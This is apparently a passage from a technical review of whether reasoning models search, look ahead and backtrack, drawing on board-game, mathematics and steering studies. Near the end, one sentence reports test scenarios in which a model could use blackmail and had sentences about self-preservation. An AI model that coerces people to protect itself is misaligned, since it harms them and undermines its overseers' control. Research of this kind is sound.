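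The scoring features came from research on people and might have been inaccurate for positions deep in the tree. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more generic set of features that counted every mix of pieces in each possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted best, and γ was zero for 10 of the 13 models. But it was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120B at medium effort. A γ of 0.44 is just high enough for a model to choose B in the example. So the claim that models give later positions almost no weight holds for most of those tested, but for the other three it depends on how the board is scored.

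The shape of the trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. The 140 traces transcribed by hand contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies and 164 moves beyond those. A first move with no written reply keeps the score it had right after the model moved, while one with a reply gets a score from after the opponent has improved its position. Minimax therefore tends to lower the scores of the moves that a model examined most closely. If a model follows up mainly the moves it already favours, the full-tree rule will predict badly even if the follow-up had some influence. Chen and colleagues' method usually identified the right rule when they simulated players that used one or the other, but they did not test it on players using some third procedure.

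A myopic model can still take the opponent's next move into account through a learned pattern, even if its written lookahead has no effect. The scoring function has a parameter for how much to count the threats of the player about to move, who is the opponent right after the model's move. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games. For example, an opponent with three in a line and a free fourth square is about to win, and a high weight on that pattern accounts for this danger without working through the moves that follow.

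### Deleting branches from the trace

Chen and colleagues tested whether the text influenced the moves at all by cutting parts out of traces from three models and having each model choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph with its role, the first move it was about, and the depth of each move it mentioned. The researchers always removed the paragraphs that announced the final choice, so that the model could not repeat it. The model then had to give its move without more reasoning.

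| Text missing from the trace | Turns in which the move changed, for each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Final decision and the chosen move's whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with the branch's shallow paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| Final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

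Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The branch about the chosen move therefore affects the choice, and its shallow paragraphs account for nearly all of the effect. This is good evidence that traces influence the answer. But the models picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns without that branch. The trace still described the board and its threats, which may be enough when there is an obvious square to block.

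The evidence that deeper text has no effect is weaker. The shallow paragraphs were those that mentioned only the model's own first moves, so a verdict such as "this move looks strong" would count as shallow even if the model had reached it by following a line five plies deep. Restoring that verdict would restore the move, whether or not the verdict came from the deep line. The deeper paragraphs that the researchers put back mentioned only the opponent's replies, so none followed a line through several moves. A more telling experiment would be to plant a losing reply deep in a line and let the model write its verdict again.

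### The comparison with human players

The human range of 4 to 6 plies is inferred from people's moves, not from anything they wrote or said. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search program to each person's moves and measured the length of the best line in the program's tree. The program predicted about 41% of moves it had not been fitted to, and its searches correlated with how long people took and where they looked. But van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the program plans later moves only loosely, and that earlier studies and the players' own accounts gave lower estimates. Someone who looks six plies ahead might write down only two. The same could be true of a model, so some of the gap may come from comparing written trees with inferred ones.

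The study of human players only partly supports Chen and colleagues' claim that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search. Over five sessions, participants gained about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks a pattern on the board. Giving people more time per move made them plan more deeply but did not make them play better.

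Beginners seem to plan much more like the models do. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. A simple program predicted people's first moves fairly well by scoring each possible move on how far it immediately advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. This is close to Chen and colleagues' myopic rule. A program that searched about five plies deep was worse at matching people's judgements of how a new game would turn out. By this comparison, some reasoning models choose moves as beginners do, although their written reasoning resembles that of experts.

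### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that minimax is hard to carry out over a long text, because the model has to find the worst reply to each candidate move and compare the results, and the relevant passages may be thousands of tokens apart. Another is that models may have learned to do something other than minimax, such as responding to the most obvious threat. The link between winning and the weight on the opponent's threats fits this second explanation well.

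Ignoring deep lines might be sensible, because a model has to keep track of the board in its text and an error at one ply carries over to the next. If it updated the board correctly 90% of the time, it would have the right position after six plies only about 53% of the time. A score for the wrong position is of little use, so a model that had learned to discount scores from deep positions would look myopic. Models do make such mistakes, and one trace discussed earlier miscounted the pieces on a three-by-three board. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how accurate the imagined positions were, so this explanation is untested.

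Experiments with specially trained models suggest that deeper search becomes useful once a model can keep track of the board. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other games. It learned to update the board, list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning, with few errors. They then trained it to write out minimax trees and end with the best move according to the tree. In one chess position, the model chose a move to d6 without search, but after writing out a small tree it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its play improved steadily with larger trees.

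So a language model can act on later positions that it writes out, at least when its training examples show the final choice following from them. Training on such examples is very different from rewarding a general model only for correct answers. The chess model also knows only board games, so its success doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 does the same.

The remaining explanation is that models may look further ahead than a problem requires. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each level, their first plans most often matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. People find long deliberation tiring, so they have a reason to stop when it isn't helping. Training a model only on whether its answer is right does little to discourage harmless lookahead,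 so the lookahead can persist even if it serves no purpose.

### What deep search costs in tokens

A deep search is also expensive to write down. If a model considers b moves at every position, a complete tree of depth d contains

b + b² + … + b^d

positions. The table assumes that b is 5, and that naming and judging a position takes 50 tokens.

| Depth | New positions at this depth | Positions in total | Tokens |
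|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | 7,750 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | 39,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 | 195,250 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,530 | 976,500 |

Even considering five moves per position is selective, since an empty four-in-a-row board has 36 possible first moves. There are 1,260 ways to play the first two plies and more than 1.4 million ways to play the first four. Schultz and colleagues trained their model on fairly small trees, with two to five moves per position and one to three levels of search, but still had to leave out the combination of five moves and three levels because it did not fit in the model's context.

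A search can examine far fewer positions by using its evaluations as it goes. In the earlier example, a player who has already found that B is worth 1 can reject A on seeing the reply worth −3, without examining the other reply. The program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to human players drops moves that look poor and extends the line that currently looks best, so it can reach six plies with far fewer than 19,530 positions. The reduction depends on good evaluations and on the search using them to decide where to look next.

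The models in the four-in-a-row study kept their trees small in a cruder way, by leaving out most of the replies. The hand-transcribed traces contain 800 first moves and 186 replies, or fewer than one reply for every four first moves. Minimax is unreliable on such a tree because the reply that refutes a move may be missing from it. Considering another first move may well then be a better use of tokens than following an existing one further.

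### Systematic and wandering exploration

If breadth matters most, a model needs to cover its options without missing some and repeating others. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do this badly. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- every step is a legal move from the one before;
- it reaches at least one solution;
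- every state it visits helps to find a solution or rule out an alternative.

A wandering exploration breaks at least one of these conditions. Lu and colleagues found many examples in puzzles where a program could check each step. When asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, once with the terms in a different order, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Other models returned to the wrong point when backtracking, or reused numbers that an earlier step had used up.

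They also explain why wandering can go unnoticed on easy problems. Imagine a tree in which each decision has two branches, with m solutions at depth d. At each decision the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q, and otherwise forgets it. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and a single solution, a model succeeds 81% of the time at depth 5, 38% at depth 20, and 8% at depth 50. With ten solutions, it succeeds almost always at depth 5, 99% of the time at depth 20, and 57% at depth 50. A model that searches carelessly would therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions. The formula overstates success because it treats the solutions as independent, whereas in a real tree one forgotten branch near the root can cut off several solutions.

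Lu and colleagues measured coverage directly by asking six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six covered a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models deteriorated sooner. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the results are weak evidence of today's limits. The task also requires very long answers, so a model may stop early because it reaches its output limit or tends to cut long answers short, not because it has lost track of the orderings.

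Lu and colleagues' definition is also stricter than the ordinary idea of search. A-star, the path-finding algorithm that Lehnert and colleagues used to generate training data, is guaranteed to find the best route, but it would fail the definition's conditions because it jumps between distant branches and because it leaves many of them unfinished. Checking a result twice would also fail. A model that wanders, trying and evaluating options but sometimes forgetting what it has tried, is therefore still searching in the ordinary sense, though inefficiently.

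Similar problems arise when a model chooses how to continue its reasoning. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) treated words such as "wait", "so" and "alternatively" as the available moves. When they let a larger model pick only the first token of each step for a smaller one, accuracy rose by 6.2% on average, although those tokens made up just 2.9% of the text. They then built a system that tries each possible opening word after each step and scores it by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer and how much progress it makes. With two small models distilled from R1, this raised accuracy by about 4 points and shortened the traces by about 22%.

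Ling and colleagues conclude that the models lack foresight about their own reasoning. That seems too strong. Opening words picked at random did 3 to 4 points worse than the models' own choices, so the models evidently choose with some skill. The gains partly reflect what the smaller model learned from a larger one.

### Lookahead in other planning tasks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. They model it as a greedy rule that always takes the step with the best immediate score. Move A in the earlier example is what they call a myopic trap, a step that looks best now but turns out badly. They prove that a greedy rule can do arbitrarily badly, because there is always a problem in which the step it prefers first leads to no reward and another leads to a large one.

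Keeping several lines open does not solve this. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions with the best scores so far. If it keeps two and there are two traps like A, it drops B before reaching the steps that show B is better. Simulating the results of each step can avoid such traps, and in some problems looking one step ahead is enough. But this is a worst-case argument, and any planner that looks a fixed distance ahead could fail in the same way if the reward were one step beyond that distance.

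Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions by following links through a database of facts. The greedy rule and beam search often fell into traps at the first step and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods no longer differed, so the differences came from that first choice. A planner that simulated later steps and carried their scores back to earlier ones did better. With this planner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model often beat GPT-4o, which used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

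These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, and the greedy rule was part of the set-up. A long trace that compares options and returns to an earlier choice need not follow that rule. The proofs apply to a reasoning model only if its choices depend on immediate scores. The best evidence on that comes from the four-in-a-row fits, which suggest that the choices of most of the models tested do, but the fits cover only one game and no model newer than 2025.

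Chess results suggest that newer closed models may be able to do more. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the puzzles across many tactical themes, while older models from the same companies mostly did far worse. Many such puzzles involve a sacrifice, which looks bad until one sees what follows, so the myopic rule with a simple score would often fail. But chess puzzles are common online, and a model may recognise the pattern instead of looking ahead. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, treats move quality and the faithfulness of the reasoning as separate measures, and puzzle scores capture only move quality. A model could also look ahead without writing any text, as the chess-playing network studied in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*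 (2026) seems to do.

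## Backtracking: what triggers it and how often it changes the answer

A model that does not use its deeper lookahead could still search by trial and error, reaching an answer, reconsidering it, and going back to find a better one. Reasoning traces contain many phrases that describe this process. To test whether the process itself occurs, researchers have compared answers before and after a reversal and looked in the activations for what triggers the reversal.

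### How often models backtrack

Estimates of how often models backtrack depend on what one counts. The simplest method is to count phrases. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed list that includes "wait", "scratch that", "actually" and "rather than". The last two often appear in sentences that revise nothing, and the paper uses its counts only to compare conditions. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* instead counts revisions of intermediate steps, and finds them in only 3% to 10% of the chunks of a trace. A chunk is more likely to backtrack if a nearby chunk does. Neither method would catch a reversal that the model never writes down, like those in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*.

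Reversals are much more common right after a model states an answer. The study that found about 8 stated answers per trace, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* by Stephen Cheng and colleagues, covers three models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled version of R1. The next word after an answer was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar 52% to 62% of the time when the answer was not the last in its trace, and at most 2% of the time when it was.

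### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this questioning corrects a wrong answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program checked whether the answer was right. The text between one candidate answer and the next counts as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

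More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers are right and leave nothing to correct. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and reflects four times on each. If it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and keeps all the right ones, only 4 of its 400 reflections (1%) are corrective, but it has removed a fifth of its errors. Qwen3-8B removed about the same share in the study. Its error rate, averaged over the five problem sets, fell from 18.8% at the first candidate answer to 15.3% at the end.

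The benefit varied widely between problem sets. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the net share of errors removed worked out from the two accuracies:

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
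| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 2,522 | 2,345 |

Reflection removed most of the errors on Math500, the easiest set, but hardly any on AIME 2024, one of the hardest. The other models show a similar contrast. On Olympiad Bench, all eight gained 3.4 to 8.6 points after their first answer, while on AIME 2024 the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1.

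The format of the answers may explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many answers in Olympiad Bench and Math500 are expressions. If a model first states an expression incompletely and then tidies it up, the count may include a correction even though the underlying answer stayed the same. When the researchers checked the extraction, people accepted 94% of 426 candidate answers. But these people saw only lines that the extractor had picked, so the check can't measure how many answers the extractor missed.

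Kang and colleagues also found that most models reflect more often on easy problems. Qwen3-8B stated about 6.9 answers per trace on Math500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. The researchers conclude that models don't match their reflection to the difficulty of the problem. The token counts suggest a weaker conclusion, since Qwen3-8B wrote more after its first answer on the harder problems, even though it restated the answer less often.

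### Why training on reflections helps

Models trained on traces full of reflection do better than models trained on shorter ones, which is odd if reflection seldom fixes anything. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace off after each of its first six candidate answers, then trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model separately on each of the six resulting datasets. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one-answer set covered 6,754 problems and the six-answer set only 3,405.

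With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the six-answer set scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the one-answer set, despite training on half as many problems. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Later corrections added only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15.

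Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This seems plausible, because a check that derives the answer by a different route is in effect a second worked solution. The models did not write more before their first answer, which makes it less likely that they had learned to search longer.

Trying to teach correction directly had no effect. The researchers gathered about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that included a correction and another with only confirmations, and varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, with no trend as that share rose. Accuracy also hardly changed.

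Kang and colleagues found a similar result for reinforcement learning when they compared two models before and after it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers raised accuracy by 7.7 points and later reflections raised it by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. These results are consistent with the Countdown experiments, where reinforcement learning made a backtracking model search better than the program it had imitated. A Countdown search backtracks before it reaches an answer, so an improvement there would show up as a better first answer.

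### Backtracking before the first answer

The study by Kang and colleagues measures only what follows the first candidate answer, and its main gap is that it misses any backtracking before then. If a model backed out of the dead end in the 4-6-8 puzzle and then solved it, the study would record a correct first answer and no correction. A model that is better at rejecting bad options before it answers has less to correct afterward. Qwen3-8B wrote over three quarters of its tokens on AIME 2025 before it stated any answer, and the study does not count any search in that text.

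Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked at whole traces. They had ten models answer 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions, 16 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned every trace into a graph of steps and marked the steps in attempts that the model had abandoned. The researchers then calculated

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps

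A model may abandon a correct step, and it can reach a wrong answer without abandoning any steps. Hard questions produce both more dead ends and more errors, so Feng and colleagues compared traces only with others on the same question. For all ten models, traces with a higher failed-step fraction were less accurate in both mathematics and science. This fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than trace length or the share of the trace spent reviewing earlier steps.

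This correlation could arise even if dead ends do no harm, because an attempt that begins with a bad idea will collect abandoned steps and is also more likely to fail. The researchers sampled 64 traces per question and selected the one with the lowest fraction of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. They count this as causal evidence, but selecting traces this way could raise accuracy even if abandoned steps were only correlated with failure.

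Feng and colleagues' editing experiment is a better test. They removed the failed branches from traces that had ended in wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that models do not fully "unsee" a mistake after backtracking from it. But because all the original answers were wrong, some would have come right on a second attempt anyway, so the gain should be compared with the gain from retrying with the unedited traces.

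If the conclusion is right, dead ends influence later reasoning, but they make it worse. In a well-run search, the searcher uses a dead end to avoid looking in the same place again, so deleting it should make the search slightly worse or leave it unchanged. The four-in-a-row models behaved more like this, since deleting their largest rejected branch almost never changed the move. However, those models had to move immediately, so there was no later reasoning for a dead end to harm.

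The timing of reversals also differs between correct and incorrect traces. In 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* finds that an isolated early reversal is often compatible with a correct answer, while incorrect traces more often contain serious reversals that persist and cluster towards the end. Comparing across questions, *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) finds that models answered correctly more than 75% of the time on questions where they seldom reconsidered, and less than 25% on those where they reconsidered most. Both results are consistent with models backtracking because they are having difficulty.

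Researchers can test whether backtracking helps a model recover by deliberately putting the model in difficulty. *BODHI* (2026) placed models at about 2,500 points in mazes where the only way forward was to undo the last move. Models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to undo it than distilled ones. The study then inserted a step from an unrelated line of reasoning into partial solutions to mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the rate at which models still reached the right answer was 4% to 7% higher for three models and 29% higher for the fourth. A planted step may be easier to spot than a model's own mistake. Still, these models could recover from a real error, and training on outcomes had made them better at it.

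Letting a model backtrack does not always improve its answers. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solved spatial puzzles one move at a time, with or without the option of undoing moves. Every model finished more puzzles with the option, and a distilled version of R1 went from finishing 50% to finishing 88%. The weaker models also solved 1.1% to 2.7% more puzzles correctly, but the stronger ones, including gpt-oss-120B, solved 1.8% to 5.8% fewer. Undoing moves lets a stuck model continue, but the model still has to evaluate the alternatives well to choose a better path.

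### What triggers a reversal

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the trigger in the activations. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary base model, with the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces, in which GPT-4o had marked the places where the text backtracks, and computed a steering vector for each model:

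v = (mean activation just before backtracking) − (mean activation overall)

Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector worked best when the researchers derived it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the reversal, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So part of what leads to a reversal is present in the activations well before the model writes "wait" or "hmm."

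The vector from the base model worked about as well as the one from the distilled model, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would score 1). But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that training on reasoning traces repurposed it. This helps explain why models can learn to backtrack from fairly few demonstrations.

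It is less clear what the direction represents. It does not simply raise the probability of the word "wait", because projecting the base model's vector directly onto the vocabulary shows no significant effect of that kind. It also had a larger effect than vectors for other types of reasoning step, although random noise produced some extra "waits" too. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals, because it is active through much of an ordinary trace, including passages where no reversal follows, and some reversals happen without it. They studied only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

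A model's activations also partly predict backtracking before it happens. In *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, probes on the activations were better than features of the text at predicting whether the next step would backtrack. With false alarms held to 5%, the best probe caught 47% of cases.

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the strongest claim against backtracking. It reports that a model settles on a reversal before writing the word that interrupts it. Removing the internal signal behind these reversals made them about half as frequent and left accuracy unchanged, in several families of models and on both mathematical and other reasoning. In one model, the paper maps a circuit with four parts:

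- a sensor;
- an evaluator, which represents whether the reasoning so far is correct;
- a gate, which combines the signals from the sensor and the evaluator;
- an actuator, which produces the word.

The base model already has all of these except the gate, which reinforcement learning adds. This fits well with the idea that training reuses the base model's representations. The gate is spread over many directions in the activations, and steering along only a few of them does not reproduce it. That may be why the single direction Ward and colleagues found accounts for only some reversals.

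A genuine search would also decide to go back before writing "wait", so the order of events is not evidence that backtracking is decorative. The evaluator is evidence against that view. If a model turns back partly because of an internal estimate that its reasoning is wrong, it is using that estimate to decide where to go next, as a search does. The argument that backtracking is decorative therefore rests on the unchanged accuracy.

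### Confidence and the decision to go on

Cheng and colleagues studied the moment after a stated answer, when the model either stops or continues. At each such point they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to the ten digits. They took up to 100 answers with high confidence and 100 with low, and subtracted the average activations:

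v = mean(high confidence) − mean(low confidence)

Adding this vector at the last token of a stated answer made a backtracking word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, depending on the model. Subtracting it made a backtracking word 36 to 42 points more likely.

Models tend to report more confidence later in a trace, so the confidence vector could have encoded position in the trace instead. A second version, built from answers matched for position, kept 89% of the effect. Another vector, built from the probability of backtracking, controlled reversals even better but had little influence on the model's reported confidence. The confidence vector therefore encodes more than a tendency to write "wait".

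They then kept steering while the model continued from an answer in the middle of its trace. Steering toward greater confidence shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,320 tokens on average and removed about four further statements of the answer. Steering toward lower confidence added about 2,510 tokens and nearly five statements. Accuracy barely changed on average when continuations from final answers were also counted. It moved by −0.6 to 0 points with more confidence and by −1.2 to +0.2 points with less.

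When they steered from the first token of the trace instead, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, with larger losses on some of the harder problems. Olmo 3 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, although that set has only 30 problems and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The evidence for Olmo 3's average loss across all five sets is stronger, because that interval excludes zero. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens restored most of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that too much confidence early on makes a model skip backtracking at pivotal steps. If so, backtracking matters most in the part of the trace that Kang and colleagues did not count.

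Models also stop for reasons other than confidence. Some traces end with a phrase such as "Given how much time I have spent", followed by an answer the model doesn't sound sure of. Natural variation along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in the two models trained with reinforcement learning, but not in the distilled model. Steering experiments show that confidence can control the decision to stop, but it is unclear how much it normally does.

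The written text also affects when models stop. Appending a confident restatement of the answer made models 16 to 44 percentage points more likely to finish within the next 128 tokens. Even a neutral sentence repeating the answer raised that likelihood by 6 to 24 points.

### From "removable" to "decorative"

An average can stay the same because opposing effects cancel out. Cheng and colleagues picked out wrong answers on problems where the model had shown it could also reach the right one, and right answers that it was capable of abandoning.

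| Steering after the answer | Wrong answers that the model corrected | Right answers that it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 18% to 19% | 9% to 13% |
| None | 16% to 17% | 7% to 12% |
| More confidence | 11% to 15% | 4% to 12% |

When the models were more confident, they corrected fewer wrong answers but, in two of the three cases, also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern shows how reversals can change answers in both directions while overall accuracy stays the same. Such backtracking would affect answers, but unreliably.

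In *Backtracking is Decorative*, about half the reversals remained after the intervention, and these may be the useful ones. A model could have one mechanism that produces "wait" in response to mild doubt and another that responds to an outright contradiction, in which case removing only the first would do little harm. Showing that backtracking as a whole has no function would require removing nearly all of it without damaging the rest of the model's reasoning.

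A realistic loss would also be hard to detect. The measurements by Kang and colleagues put the whole benefit of reflection after the first answer at 1.4 to 3.5 points. Removing a random half of it should then cost about 0.7 to 1.8 points. If a model is right 80% of the time and answers 1,000 questions in each of two independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the runs is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.018

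or 1.8 points, which is as large as the effect. Using the same questions in both runs and sampling each one many times would make the test more sensitive. Any claim that accuracy did not change is only as strong as the smallest change the test could have found.

The evidence is mixed on whether backtracking's rare corrections matter most on hard problems, which many benchmarks may lack. Corrections after the first answer were rarest on AIME 2024. On AIME 2026, about 95% of the traces by Olmo 3 and Qwen3 gave only one distinct answer, a higher share than these models' averages over all five sets. But steering from the start did the most damage on some of the harder sets. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, training on backtracking helped in Sudoku, where an early mistake ruins a long series of later steps. Harder problems may therefore make backtracking more useful before the first answer,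 but not much more useful afterwards.

Stopping traces early gives a direct estimate of how much reflection after a first answer contributes to accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as one appeared. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2025 it fell by 5.8 points, twice what reflection had added on that set in uninterrupted traces. The detector probably fired too early in some traces and cut off reasoning the model still needed. They then added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether reflection would help, and if so, let Qwen3-8B continue to a third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%. Most of the text after a first answer is therefore redundant, but nobody has yet found a way to cut it without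 losing some correct answers.

### Stopping on confidence and stopping a search

A rule based on confidence stops once the model's estimate p that its answer is right passes some threshold. A rule based on search also takes account of what remains to be tried. Let r be the chance that further reasoning would correct a wrong answer, and b the chance that it would spoil a right one. The expected change in accuracy from continuing is

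(1 − p) × r − p × b

This is positive when p is below r / (r + b). In the table above, Olmo 3 without steering had r = 0.16 and b = 0.07, which gives a threshold of about 0.70. For Qwen3, with r = 0.16 and b = 0.12, it is about 0.57. The real thresholds may be quite different, because these rates come from answers chosen for being changeable and the formula leaves out token use.

The two rules would be the same if r and b never changed, but they give different results when a model has run out of ideas or still has a good one to try. A searcher with nothing left to try should stop even if its confidence is low, and the traces that end in resignation roughly fit this pattern. If it has a promising untested alternative, it should continue even if it is fairly confident. When to stop also depends on the kind of problem. In the 4-6-8 puzzle, a checked solution ends the search because p is then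 close to 1 and the untried paths are irrelevant. In four-in-a-row, no check can show that a promising move is the best one, so the searcher has to take into account how many squares it has not yet considered.

The behaviour Cheng and colleagues observed looks more like the confidence rule. The models stated the same answer five to nine times, mostly without proposing a different one, and changing their confidence was enough to shorten or lengthen the trace. The second result is also consistent with search, since a search would respond to p too.

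Repeated checking can be a sensible way to build confidence in an answer if the checks are independent. Suppose an answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, and a check passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Passing one check raises the probability to 0.89, and passing a second raises it to 0.94. A check that repeats the original reasoning might pass 95% of wrong answers, so passing it would raise the probability only to 0.81. The models that Kang and colleagues trained seldom followed a wrong answer with a right one, which suggests that their checks were closer to repeating the original reasoning than to checking it independently.

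A cleaner test would compare pairs of traces that end in the same answer with the same measured confidence, where the model mentions a promising approach in only one trace and never tries it. A model that stops on confidence alone should stop equally often after both traces, whereas a model that is searching should more often continue after the one with the untried approach and go back to that approach.

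## Whether the written steps cause the answer

If a trace carries out a search, writing that a branch is a dead end should change what the model tries next, and so help determine its answer. The evidence is mixed. In four-in-a-row, deleting rejected branches almost never changed the move, but deleting the branch about the chosen move often did. Suppressing about half of all reversals left accuracy unchanged. Tests of individual steps in mathematics and arithmetic have also produced results that seem to conflict, but the tests measure different things, and some use tasks that hardly need a trace.

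### Ways to intervene on a trace

An example in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows what each method can miss. The researchers asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits. In its 13th sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 binary digits, and pointed out the conflict with 20. It then checked its arithmetic and explained the earlier mistake.

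The simplest test of whether a step affects the answer is to delete it and keep everything after it. Deleting the 13th sentence would probably leave the answer at 19, because the conversion and its result would still be in the text. But that sentence led the model to write the conversion, and the test misses this effect. A step can also look useless because another step repeats its content.

Researchers can instead delete a step and all the text after it, then let the model continue from there. The model may write the missing step again in other words, so Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample until the content no longer reappears. They define a step's resilience as the number of resamples this takes, and they measure the step's effect only once its content is completely absent. In test scenarios where a model could use blackmail, they found that its sentences about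 self-preservation had little effect on whether it did.

Corrupting a step, for example by changing a number, tests more directly whether the model uses the step's content. But the model may correct the error, or rely less on text it would not have written. In decision-making tasks, Macar and colleagues found that inserting text had small and unstable effects compared with selecting among continuations the model had written itself.

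Many studies measure a step's effect by making the model answer immediately after it. This misses steps that matter because of the later steps they lead to. In one reasoning trace, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that the 13th sentence was important when they forced an answer right after it, because the model had not yet done any of the conversion that the sentence led to.

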